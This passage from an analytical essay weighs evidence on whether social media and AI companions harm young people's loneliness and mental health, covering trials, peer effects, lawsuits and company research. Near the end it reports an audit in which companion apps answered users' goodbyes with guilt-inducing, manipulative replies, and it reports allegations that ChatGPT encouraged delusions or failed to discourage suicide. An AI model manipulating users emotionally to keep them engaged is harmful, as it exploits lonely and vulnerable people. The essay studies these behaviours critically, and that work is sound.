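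Comparing chatbot users with people who play word games helps to isolate the effect of the conversation. Comparing them with people who talk to a peer shows whether a university should pay for chatbots or for a buddy scheme. For forecasting what happens as companions spread, the closest comparison is with people who carry on as usual, because it includes the effect of losing whatever the companion displaces.

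The French trial can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of talking about something personal every day, because the comparison group had no such task. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes prolong rumination. If so, writing about one's problems in a diary for a month might also make people lonelier. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students given a companion designed for wellness became less lonely than students who weren't. The French participants used whatever AI tool they liked, and the difference in product or age may explain the different results.

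### Starting and stopping

One trial has tested quitting AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied the design of the Facebook trial. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty services. The long break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the short one, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People on the long break also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the long break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

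This fits the French result, since starting made people lonelier and stopping made them less so. But it isn't really a trial of AI companions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think people who can't ask ChatGPT ask each other. Some participants turned to family for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. If that is the mechanism, forecasters who count only companion users will miss some of AI's effect on loneliness, because a student who only asks ChatGPT about chemistry no longer has to ring a classmate.

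The result is also fragile. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. In the 14-day group 86% finished, against 74% in the one-day group. Uneven dropout can create a spurious difference, although the estimates were similar after correcting for it. The trial found no significant effect on mood. Mood did improve in the Facebook trial, but by so little that a trial of 625 people would probably have missed it.

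Neither a trial of quitting nor a trial of starting measures the effect of years of use. A quitting trial estimates what happens to established users over a few weeks without the product, including any withdrawal, and can only detect harm that goes away in that time. If a girl has drifted away from her friends over three years of scrolling, six weeks off Instagram won't restore those friendships, so the trial will understate the harm. A starting trial estimates the effect of the first few weeks of use on people who hadn't sought out the product. In the study by Fang and colleagues, 72% of participants had never used a companion app. The results of such a trial include the effect of novelty but miss any attachment that takes months to form.

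Randomised experiments also assign people behaviour they would normally choose for themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with ChatGPT in which people told to discuss personal topics had conversations about emotional support 43% of the time, compared with under 10% for people who could discuss anything. Most of the first group were therefore doing something they wouldn't have done on their own, and, as the title suggests, AI support may work differently for people who want it.

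Quitting trials have the opposite problem, because they exclude the most devoted users. Allcott and colleagues included only people who would quit for $25 a week, and Zhao and colleagues only those who would quit for $40. De Freitas reports a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. Few of them would give up their companion for $40, so a trial offering that amount would miss the people a regulator would most want to know about.

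Trials in which users quit are better for forecasting what a ban would do to current users, while trials in which non-users start are better for forecasting what happens as new users arrive. However, nobody has yet run a trial of starting for longer than a few weeks.

### How expectations affect the answers

A drug trial can give its comparison group a placebo, but an experiment that asks people to quit Instagram has no equivalent. Participants know they have quit, and many have heard that quitting should make them happier. If they then report feeling happier, some of the reported improvement may come from hoping to feel better or wanting to please the researchers.

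*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025) illustrates how large the results can be without random assignment. It followed 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them a week off social media. The 295 who accepted reported a fall of 0.37 standard deviations in depression and 0.44 in anxiety. Those figures are more than three times the effect that Allcott and colleagues found for the group that gained most from quitting Instagram. These participants chose to take the week off, presumably because many of them thought it would help, and the study had no randomised comparison group to show how much they would have improved anyway.

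Paying the comparison group to quit for a week, as Allcott and colleagues did, reduces this problem because both groups have quit and both know what the study is about. It doesn't remove the problem, since the treatment group's six weeks is obviously the longer break. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues were concerned that asking about loneliness before and after a conversation would let people guess the expected answer, so they ran a version that asked only afterwards, which produced the difference of 0.40. Participants given a cheerful chatbot could probably still guess its purpose.

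In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52, and they mostly said that the effect was good. But they scored no differently on the social health questionnaire. There was a similar correlation, of 0.33, among people who had been playing word games. Some of them credited Wordle with a mind, and those who did so more also tended to report a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Some people probably give high answers to every question of this kind.

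Participants' expectations are less likely to distort outcomes that don't depend on feelings. In the French trial, the extra dinners alone are harder to explain by expectation than the rise in loneliness, even though participants reported both. Phone records and message logs would be better still, because they don't rely on participants' own reports.

### Why few trials include teenagers

All the companion trials in the table tested adults, the youngest of whom were first-year university students. This is partly a matter of convenience, since trials with younger teenagers need parental consent. Guingrich and Graziano, like Zhao and colleagues, recruited through Prolific, whose members are adults. The larger obstacle is ethical, because after the French result it would be hard to justify asking a lonely thirteen-year-old to confide in a chatbot every day for a month.

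Withholding a product is easier to justify than handing it out, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a social media trial on that principle. NIH's *Causal Effects of Exposure to Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2024) describes a plan by researchers at Georgetown University to recruit 500 children aged 11 to 14 whose parents have already decided to buy them a first smartphone. Half the children, chosen at random, get the phone without restrictions, and the other half get it without social media for three months. An app on the phone records what the children do, so the researchers don't have to rely on the children's guesses. The funding runs to July 2028.

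This trial tests the effect of starting to use social media, so it is more comparable with the companion trials than the Facebook experiment is. It also covers the ages at which the Melbourne study found the largest associations. But with 250 children in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller effect after adjusting for how the children felt at the start. If the effect is about as large as Facebook's was in adults, the trial will most likely find nothing significant, and people will cite it as evidence that social media is safe. The interval around the estimate will be more useful to a forecaster than whether the result is significant.

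The same design would work for AI companions. Researchers could recruit families who are about to let a child use chatbots and randomly give some of the children a version that declines to act as a friend or partner for the first three months. All the children would still have help with homework, so the trial would isolate the effect of companionship from that of a chatbot's other uses. The trial would need about 1,600 children in each group to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, so an AI company would probably have to help run it, as Meta did with Facebook.

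## Effects on whole peer groups and generations

Trials on single users leave the participants' friends on social media, so Felton thinks they can't test a claim about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined. He compares quitting alone to giving up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated block of flats. A tenant who gives up alone still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so a trial that followed only her would make quitting look much less useful than it would be if the whole building gave up. (He adds that he isn't suggesting social media is as harmful as cigarettes.)

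The difference is easier to see in symbols. Write Y(own, peers) for a girl's depression score, where 1 means quitting social media and 0 means carrying on. Y(1, 0) is then her score if she quits while her schoolmates carry on. Felton defines two effects, each averaged over everyone in the population:

- local effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The gap between the local and global effects is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), or how much a girl who has already quit changes when everybody else quits too. Trials on single users can't measure this gap because no participant's schoolmates have all quit. Suppose a girl's score is 12 now, would be 11.8 if she quit alone, and would be 10 if the whole school quit. With a standard deviation of 5, the local effect is an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, about what people gained by leaving Instagram, and the global effect is an improvement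 of 0.4.

Felton still doesn't endorse the social media hypothesis, since this removes only one objection to it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and expect trials on single users to systematically underestimate the effects of social media. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definitions, and quitting as a group could also turn out worse than quitting alone. For example, a boy with a rare illness might have close friends who have the same illness and live in other cities. If he quits alone, they will probably find another way to reach him. If they all quit, the group may fall apart, and he could end up worse off than he is now.

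### How other people's use could affect someone who quits

Felton describes four routes. The simplest is shared content. A girl who has deleted Instagram still sees it when her friends hold up their phones at lunch, and she may keep comparing herself with the people in the posts. Another is that moods spread. If Instagram makes her friends anxious, they may talk about their worries with her until she is anxious too.

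A teenager who quits social media alone can be worse off because she is excluded, for example when her classmates arrange everything on Snapchat. If her friends rarely meet in person, she also has fewer chances to see them, whether or not she feels left out.

The last route is institutional change. If gloomy stories spread better on social media, newspapers may publish more of them, and a girl who reads the news will see them even if she has no social media accounts. But some institutional change probably helps. Felton mentions pressure on companies to remove harmful content and demand for lockboxes that keep people off their phones. A trial that took a whole school offline could capture the first three routes but not this one, because newspapers wouldn't change what they publish in response to one school.

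### Students who would pay to switch off TikTok

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best evidence on exclusion, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks, first alone and then if other participating students at their university were paid to give it up too. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part to give it up, themselves included. Students knew they might have to act on their answers, because the researchers planned to pick an offer at random and hold some students to it.

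| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everybody to leave. People who didn't use TikTok were even keener on everybody leaving, and 83% of them would have paid something for it. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave.

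The TikTok figures don't fit together perfectly, since 60% of users valued its existence negatively over four weeks but only 33% wanted a world without it. Some students may have wanted a month's break from TikTok more than its abolition. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a draft of the full paper, Bursztyn and colleagues also report that only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. On average, participants thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening.

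The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps. Fear of missing out is rarely why people use these apps, but their value also fell when the question was about everyone giving them up, so part of the drop for TikTok may come from how people answer such questions. However, the value of navigation apps stayed well above zero, and only 5% wanted a world without them. The experiment is good evidence that many students feel trapped, but it doesn't measure their mental health. A student could resent TikTok for wasting her evenings without being depressed by it.

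### A month offline with the household

A trial in Indonesia compared quitting social media alone with quitting alongside others in the household. The polling firm SMRC and Princeton University recruited 1,502 adults who used social media nearly every day (SMRC, *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups: 399 were asked to give it up for a month, 701 were asked to do so together with any willing adults in their household, and 402 carried on as usual.

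Compared with people who did not quit, those who quit alone improved by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale of overall wellbeing, and those who quit with their household improved by 1.6. Judging by the spread of the scores, these gains are roughly 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations. Sleep and anxiety also improved more in the household group, but depression fell more among people who quit alone (2.1 points) than among those who quit with their household (1.4 points).

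Only the household group's improvement in overall wellbeing was statistically significant, but SMRC reports no direct test of one group against the other, and chance could easily explain a gap of 0.8 points. Felton cites an unpublished paper, apparently on the same trial, as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. He also notes that only about a third of the other household members complied, so the benefit could be bigger if everyone quit together. However, the trial involved households, and teenagers are probably more worried about being left out by their classmates than by their parents.

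### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known study of whole communities uses Facebook's first two years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Students needed an email address from a college with access, so all the students at a given college got access at about the same time. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates.

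Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. If a score for poor mental health rose by 3 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, the estimated effect would be 2 points. This cancels out permanent differences between colleges and anything that affects all students alike, such as a weak job market. The survey data don't show who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined, which makes it close to a global effect.

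Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues equate to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. The effect grew with longer exposure. It was larger among students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, who may have had more reason to think others were having a better time. The researchers also calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. They call the assumptions behind this figure relatively strong, and it extrapolates an effect measured over a few semesters to a much longer period.

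In Gupta's *Social media harms teens' mental health, mounting evidence shows*, the economist Scott Cunningham calls the study the "crown jewel" of the causal evidence. Eckles (2023), who has worked for Facebook and received research funding from it, is less convinced in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Facebook reached elite universities first and community colleges among the last, so the study depends heavily on comparing students at places like Harvard with students at community colleges. Before Facebook, the two groups' mental health differed by about as much as the estimated effect, and Eckles doubts that it would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

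Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14. It also stops being statistically significant without the last group. Braghieri and colleagues replied that students at the first colleges had the longest exposure and may have been more vulnerable, so leaving them out could lower the estimate even if the effect is real. They also found harm when they compared students at the same college who had different lengths of exposure, and Eckles doesn't assess that analysis.

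Even at face value, 0.085 isn't much larger than the 0.060 that adults gained by leaving Facebook on their own in 2020. The two studies are too different for the ratio to mean much, since one is about students joining an early Facebook that had no feed for most of the period studied, and the other is about adults quitting a much later version. Still, the comparison doesn't support the view that global effects are ten times larger than local ones.

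### Has teenage mental health recovered?

Teenage mental health in the United States has partly recovered, and nearly all of the improvement in depression since 2021 had come by 2024. The American Hospital Association, citing SAMHSA's survey, reports that 15.4% of 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in 2024, only slightly above the 2025 rate. The share who had serious thoughts of suicide fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024.

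This survey's methods changed, so it can't show whether depression has returned to its pre-2012 level. CBS News reports that SAMHSA has cautioned against direct comparisons with results from before 2021. CDC's survey of high school students covers the earlier period and shows only a partial recovery.

Unless teenagers cut back heavily on social media after 2021, something else must have lowered their rate of depression by more than five percentage points. The end of the pandemic is the obvious candidate. K-12 Dive, an education news site, also reports that many school systems added mental health staff and support. But the pandemic can't explain the decline in teenagers' wellbeing before 2020.

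The 2008 recession, one of the alternative causes Odgers proposes, fits those earlier years better. Haidt blames the loss of free play as well as phones, but it is in effect a rival explanation, since a larger effect from lost play could mean a smaller one from phones. Hospitals also changed how they record self-harm, though Felton cites research showing a substantial rise in emergency visits even after allowing for this. Teenagers may have become more willing to admit to sadness, but that wouldn't have raised the number of suicides.

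The shares of the rise explained by each cause don't have to add up to 100%, because, as Felton points out, two causes can strengthen each other. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would be depressed with neither a recession nor social media, 11% with either one alone, and 15% with both. Removing either cause would then eliminate four of the five extra percentage points. So showing that the recession was responsible for 80% of the rise would not show that social media was responsible for at most 20%.

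Felton knows of no formal method for estimating how much each cause contributed to a national trend like this one. For now, researchers have to rule out rival explanations one at a time, which is harder when the causes build up gradually and nobody knows how soon their effects should appear.

### Which routes apply to AI companions

Felton wrote his four routes with social media in mind, and applying them to AI companions rests mostly on reasoning so far. Exclusion is probably much weaker with companions, because a girl can use Replika without her friends being on it and won't miss an invitation if she doesn't use it. A teenager should therefore find it easier to quit a companion alone than to quit social media alone, unless talking about chatbots becomes a large part of her friends' social life.

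A teenager who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have confided in a classmate, in which case the classmate loses a conversation too. If each pupil in a class of 30 starts two serious conversations a week with classmates, each takes part in about four, counting those that others start. If half the pupils then take one of their two weekly worries to a chatbot instead, the number of conversations in the class falls from 60 to 45. The chatbot users now take part in about 2.5 each, and the other pupils in about 3.5.

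The half of the class that uses chatbots has lost 1.5 conversations a week per pupil, and the other half has lost 0.5, so the average loss is one. A researcher who compares the two halves will find a gap of one conversation. Since only half the class uses chatbots, she may conclude that the average pupil has lost half a conversation a week. Choosing the users at random wouldn't prevent this error, because the non-users would still be affected.

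The closest evidence is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. The gap in daily social interactions grew over that time. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The people they turned to must have gained some conversation too, but the trial didn't survey them. And since it wasn't a trial of companions, it gives little idea of how much less pupils at a school would confide in each other if some of them used companions.

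If everyone stopped using AI at the same time, the effect per person could be larger or smaller than in that trial. More people would be looking for someone to talk to, which would help lonely teenagers who don't like to call first. But it might burden the one patient listener in a class, who could get four calls a night instead of one.

Companions could also affect the moods of their users' friends, for better or worse. If companions make users more depressed, some of that may spread to their friends. But friends can also make each other feel worse by going over the same problems together, so they may be better off if a chatbot replaces some of those conversations. A teenager who has calmed down by talking to a chatbot might also listen better to a friend the next day.

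Chatbots seem unlikely to affect peer groups much through shared content, because the conversations are private, though teenagers can show each other a chatbot's replies or pass on its advice. Changes in institutions could matter more in the long run. A school might employ fewer counsellors because its pupils have chatbots, which would leave fewer adults for pupils who don't want to confide in a machine. But a school could also hire more counsellors in response to worries about chatbots.

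### How researchers could measure the effect on non-users

A cheap first step would be to ask pupils the same questions about AI companions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about TikTok. If pupils without a companion feel little exclusion, they should want about as much money to give one up alone as to give it up along with the rest of their year. A large gap would suggest that companions have social effects that are hard to see because pupils use them in private.

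A trial that randomises schools could measure those effects directly. In some schools, every family about to let a child use chatbots would get a restricted version that declines to act as a friend. In others, a random half of these families would get it, and in the rest, none would. Researchers could then compare children who have the ordinary version in the schools that were split with children in the schools where no family got the restricted version. Both groups have the same chatbot, so any difference in loneliness should come from their classmates' use.

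Such trials have to be large, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. If 100 pupils take part in each school and 2% of the variation in loneliness is between schools, a trial comparing two groups of schools needs about 47 schools in each group to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. That is 4,700 pupils per group, three times as many as a trial that assigns pupils individually needs. Children can also open another chatbot on their own phones, and the low compliance among Indonesian households suggests that many would.

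Staggered launches are another possibility. A companion released through an app store reaches every school on the same day, but companies sometimes introduce features region by region, and school districts adopt chatbots at different times. Facebook's rollout was harder to learn from because elite universities came first. A company could avoid that problem by randomizing the order of regions, and it should record exact launch dates. Braghieri and colleagues knew only the semester in which Facebook reached each surveyed college, because the survey's owners were protecting the colleges' privacy.

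Researchers can study sudden withdrawals as well as launches. When a company closes a product or bars minors from it, as Character.AI has done with open-ended chats, researchers can compare schools where many pupils used it with schools where few did. Pupils who never used the product would be the most informative. They haven't lost a companion, so if they become less lonely in schools where many others lost one, the most likely reason is that their classmates have started talking to them again.

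Many users would presumably move to another chatbot after a product was withdrawn, which would make the effect look smaller. Schools with many users may also have had lonelier pupils to begin with, so researchers need to know how lonely the pupils were before the withdrawal. Companies may give little notice, so researchers would have to survey pupils about loneliness and companion use every few months, before anyone knows which product will be withdrawn.

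## Individual cases, lawsuits and company research

Courts and coroners investigate what happened to one person. They see evidence that no survey collects, such as the posts a girl saved in her last months or everything a boy typed to a chatbot, and can use it to trace how a product might have harmed someone. A case can therefore show that a harm is possible and how it comes about, but not how common it is, because courts and coroners don't investigate teenagers who used the same product and came to no harm.

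A few cases can come close to proving a cause if the outcome is rare enough. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug thalidomide to malformed limbs after seeing a small number of affected babies, because hardly any babies were born that way otherwise. Depression is common among people with and without phones, so a case of depression in an Instagram user is much weaker evidence that the app caused it.

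### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He thought the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and about 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

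Walker also said that algorithms had sent Molly some of this material without her asking for it, and that some of it discouraged her from seeking help. Survey researchers usually treat "sad teenagers look for sad content" and "sad content makes teenagers sadder" as rival explanations of the same correlation, but in Molly's case both were probably true.

Meta's head of health and wellbeing policy defended many of the posts as people expressing their feelings, but apologised for some that had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's representative accepted that Pinterest had not been safe when Molly used it.

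"More than minimal" is a low threshold, and a contribution can meet it without being the main cause. No one counted the posts seen by equally depressed girls who survived, so we also don't know whether 13% was unusual.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Juries ruled against Meta twice in two days in March 2026. New Mexico brought the first case, arguing that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations, with a total penalty of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered several changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

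The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July. A second trial with individual plaintiffs, against Meta and Snap, began in late October.

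The largest case ended without a verdict. Four states were in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta also accepted changes including a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts.

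The settlement is very little evidence about whether Meta's product harms teenagers, because a company could sensibly pay that much even if it believed its product was harmless. The settlement cost Meta about one month's revenue. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible, but even a 1.2% chance of losing that much would be an expected loss as large as the settlement.

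The Los Angeles verdict addresses causation, but only for one person. California juries in negligence cases generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause. Lawyers also tend to bring their strongest cases first, so early plaintiffs aren't typical users.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts keep rejecting the premise behind the verdicts. This is a good objection to citing the verdicts as proof that social media caused the national decline in teenage mental health. It is weaker against the Los Angeles verdict itself, because social media could severely harm a few people even if its average effect is tiny, and the jury had to decide only whether the plaintiff was one of them.

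Techdirt also argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, by relabelling choices about content as defects in product design. Section 230 will probably help chatbot companies less, because their own models write the replies. If so, a forecaster should expect courts to let lawsuits over AI companions proceed sooner than they did with Instagram, whatever the evidence on average harm by then.

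### Meta's own studies

Some of the evidence against Meta came from its own researchers. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large cache of internal documents in 2021, and lawsuits have since revealed more. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post by Haidt and Rausch on After Babel, introduces a catalogue of 31 internal studies from 2018 to 2024. Haidt and Rausch give these studies extra weight because Meta knows what its users saw.

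According to a slide from the 2021 leak, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied, correctly, that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it made things worse. But both figures are based on girls' opinions about what had affected them rather than on measured effects, so Meta can't easily dismiss the first while relying on the second.

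The most disputed study is Project Mercury, an experiment in which Meta and the research firm Nielsen set out in 2019 to have people stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. In court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025, US school districts allege that Meta then shelved the work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed.

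Meta's objection is serious, but participants' expectations can distort almost any quitting trial, and Meta could have published the results with that warning. After Babel presents the pilot as confirmation of the academic experiments. Its result is in the same direction, but without an effect size nobody can tell whether it is closer to the 0.06 standard deviations of the largest Facebook trial or to the 0.25 of the smaller ones. The pilot should therefore barely change a forecast of how much harm a platform does, though it is better evidence about what a company may do with an unwelcome result.

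The 31 studies are also a skewed sample. Most of what the public knows about them comes from a whistleblower and lawyers suing Meta, and both had reason to pick the most damaging material. Meta's own publications are skewed the other way. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) list papers by Meta researchers suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. They accept that each finding may be true, but point out that a company can mislead by publishing only its favorable findings.

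Their paper also compares statistical standards. One Meta study of wellbeing benefits counted results as significant at p < 0.1. In the 2020 election research that Meta ran with academics, quitting Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6% (p = 0.015), but the researchers called this non-significant after correcting for the number of tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the standard was more lenient for benefits than for harms. I put less weight on this comparison than they do, because the study of benefits dates from 2010 and standards have become much stricter since then.

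A problem more relevant to wellbeing is that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the same collaboration, without telling readers of the resulting papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The largest trial of quitting Facebook and Instagram took place during those weeks, so its participants may have given up platforms with less harmful content than usual. But the measures targeted election content, so they probably had little effect on how young women felt about their bodies.

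### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the first prominent case about an AI companion. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI. She sued that October, alleging that the company had released a dangerous product to children. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to minors.

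The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death that April. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

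Both sides describe the same conversations, and both descriptions could be accurate. A transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, which is far more than Molly Russell's family had, but it can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

The case did help to reveal one way harm could occur. OpenAI acknowledged that same August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Trials in which people chat for five or ten minutes a day would probably never detect this problem, however many people took part.

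Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued it in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policy. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

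An accusation of misleading the public doesn't depend on the average teenager being worse off. The states could win, or obtain a large settlement, even if every experiment on AI companions found an average effect of zero, and they could lose on legal grounds even if the product was doing real damage. A court result would therefore be a poor stand-in for harm in a forecasting question. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle, and at that pace the new case would last until the summer of 2029.

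### Over a million users a week

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often its users show signs of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% of weekly users was about 800,000 people.

| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
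| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are large numbers of people, and how ChatGPT answers them matters a great deal. But the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Suppose that 1% of users would go through a suicidal crisis in a given year anyway, that each crisis lasts eight weeks, and that everyone in one mentions it to ChatGPT every week. Then 1% × 8/52, or 0.15%, of users would mention a crisis in any one week. I made up these inputs, but they show that OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT causing no crises, or with it causing many if most people in a crisis never mention it to ChatGPT.

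The same reasoning applies to deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, more than 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. A dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number.

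Rare events are also hard to count. If 0.10% of users were in crisis, and a detector caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such conversations can change the figures considerably.

Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a little different, because it can't exist without ChatGPT, so the open question is whether the attachment does harm. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes an earlier study with MIT in which OpenAI analysed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed them about how they felt. Most treated ChatGPT as a tool. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though reverse causation could again explain this.

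Alongside its 2025 estimates, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and cut unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%. That is encouraging, although OpenAI decided which replies counted as unsatisfactory and ran the tests itself.

### When users say goodbye

Outsiders can study a companion app without the company's help by posing as users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model chat with six apps, including Character.AI, Replika and Chai. After four replies from the app, the simulated user said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some of these suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said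 goodbye.

Five of the six apps did this, at an average rate of 37% according to Wired's report on the audit. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app, so a companion app can evidently work without doing this. De Freitas quotes one reply as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, a role-played character grabbed the user's wrist.

In experiments with ordinary adults, manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, mostly because people were curious or annoyed. De Freitas suggests that people also feel responsible for a companion that seems to need them. If he is right, guilt about leaving should predict how much users withdraw from their friends, even after controlling for how much comfort the companion gives them. Nobody appears to have tested this in teenagers, who De Freitas thinks may be especially vulnerable.

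The audit measures what the apps do, not whether it harms users. Staying another five minutes does little harm, and an app may reply differently to someone who has used it for a year than to a simulated user after four messages. The audit also can't show whether a company designed these replies or its model learned them from romantic fiction. The difference may not matter much to a regulator, since the company can test for such replies either way.

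Other researchers have used the same approach to study ordinary conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes 40 dialogues between simulated users and Replika, which was set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%, while annoyance and anger each appeared in fewer than 1%. Few human partners respond this way, but neither study can show what happens to a real person who gets used to it.

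### Who holds the conversations

Researchers need records of real users for that, and the companies have them. The history of data sharing in social media is discouraging. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project with Meta in which academics waited almost two years for data, then discovered after publishing several papers that a large group of users was missing. In a newer project, four laboratories will receive data about teenage users but may not ask which posts those teenagers saw, which was the question at the centre of the Russell inquest. Meta's own researchers have studied that question and found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others.

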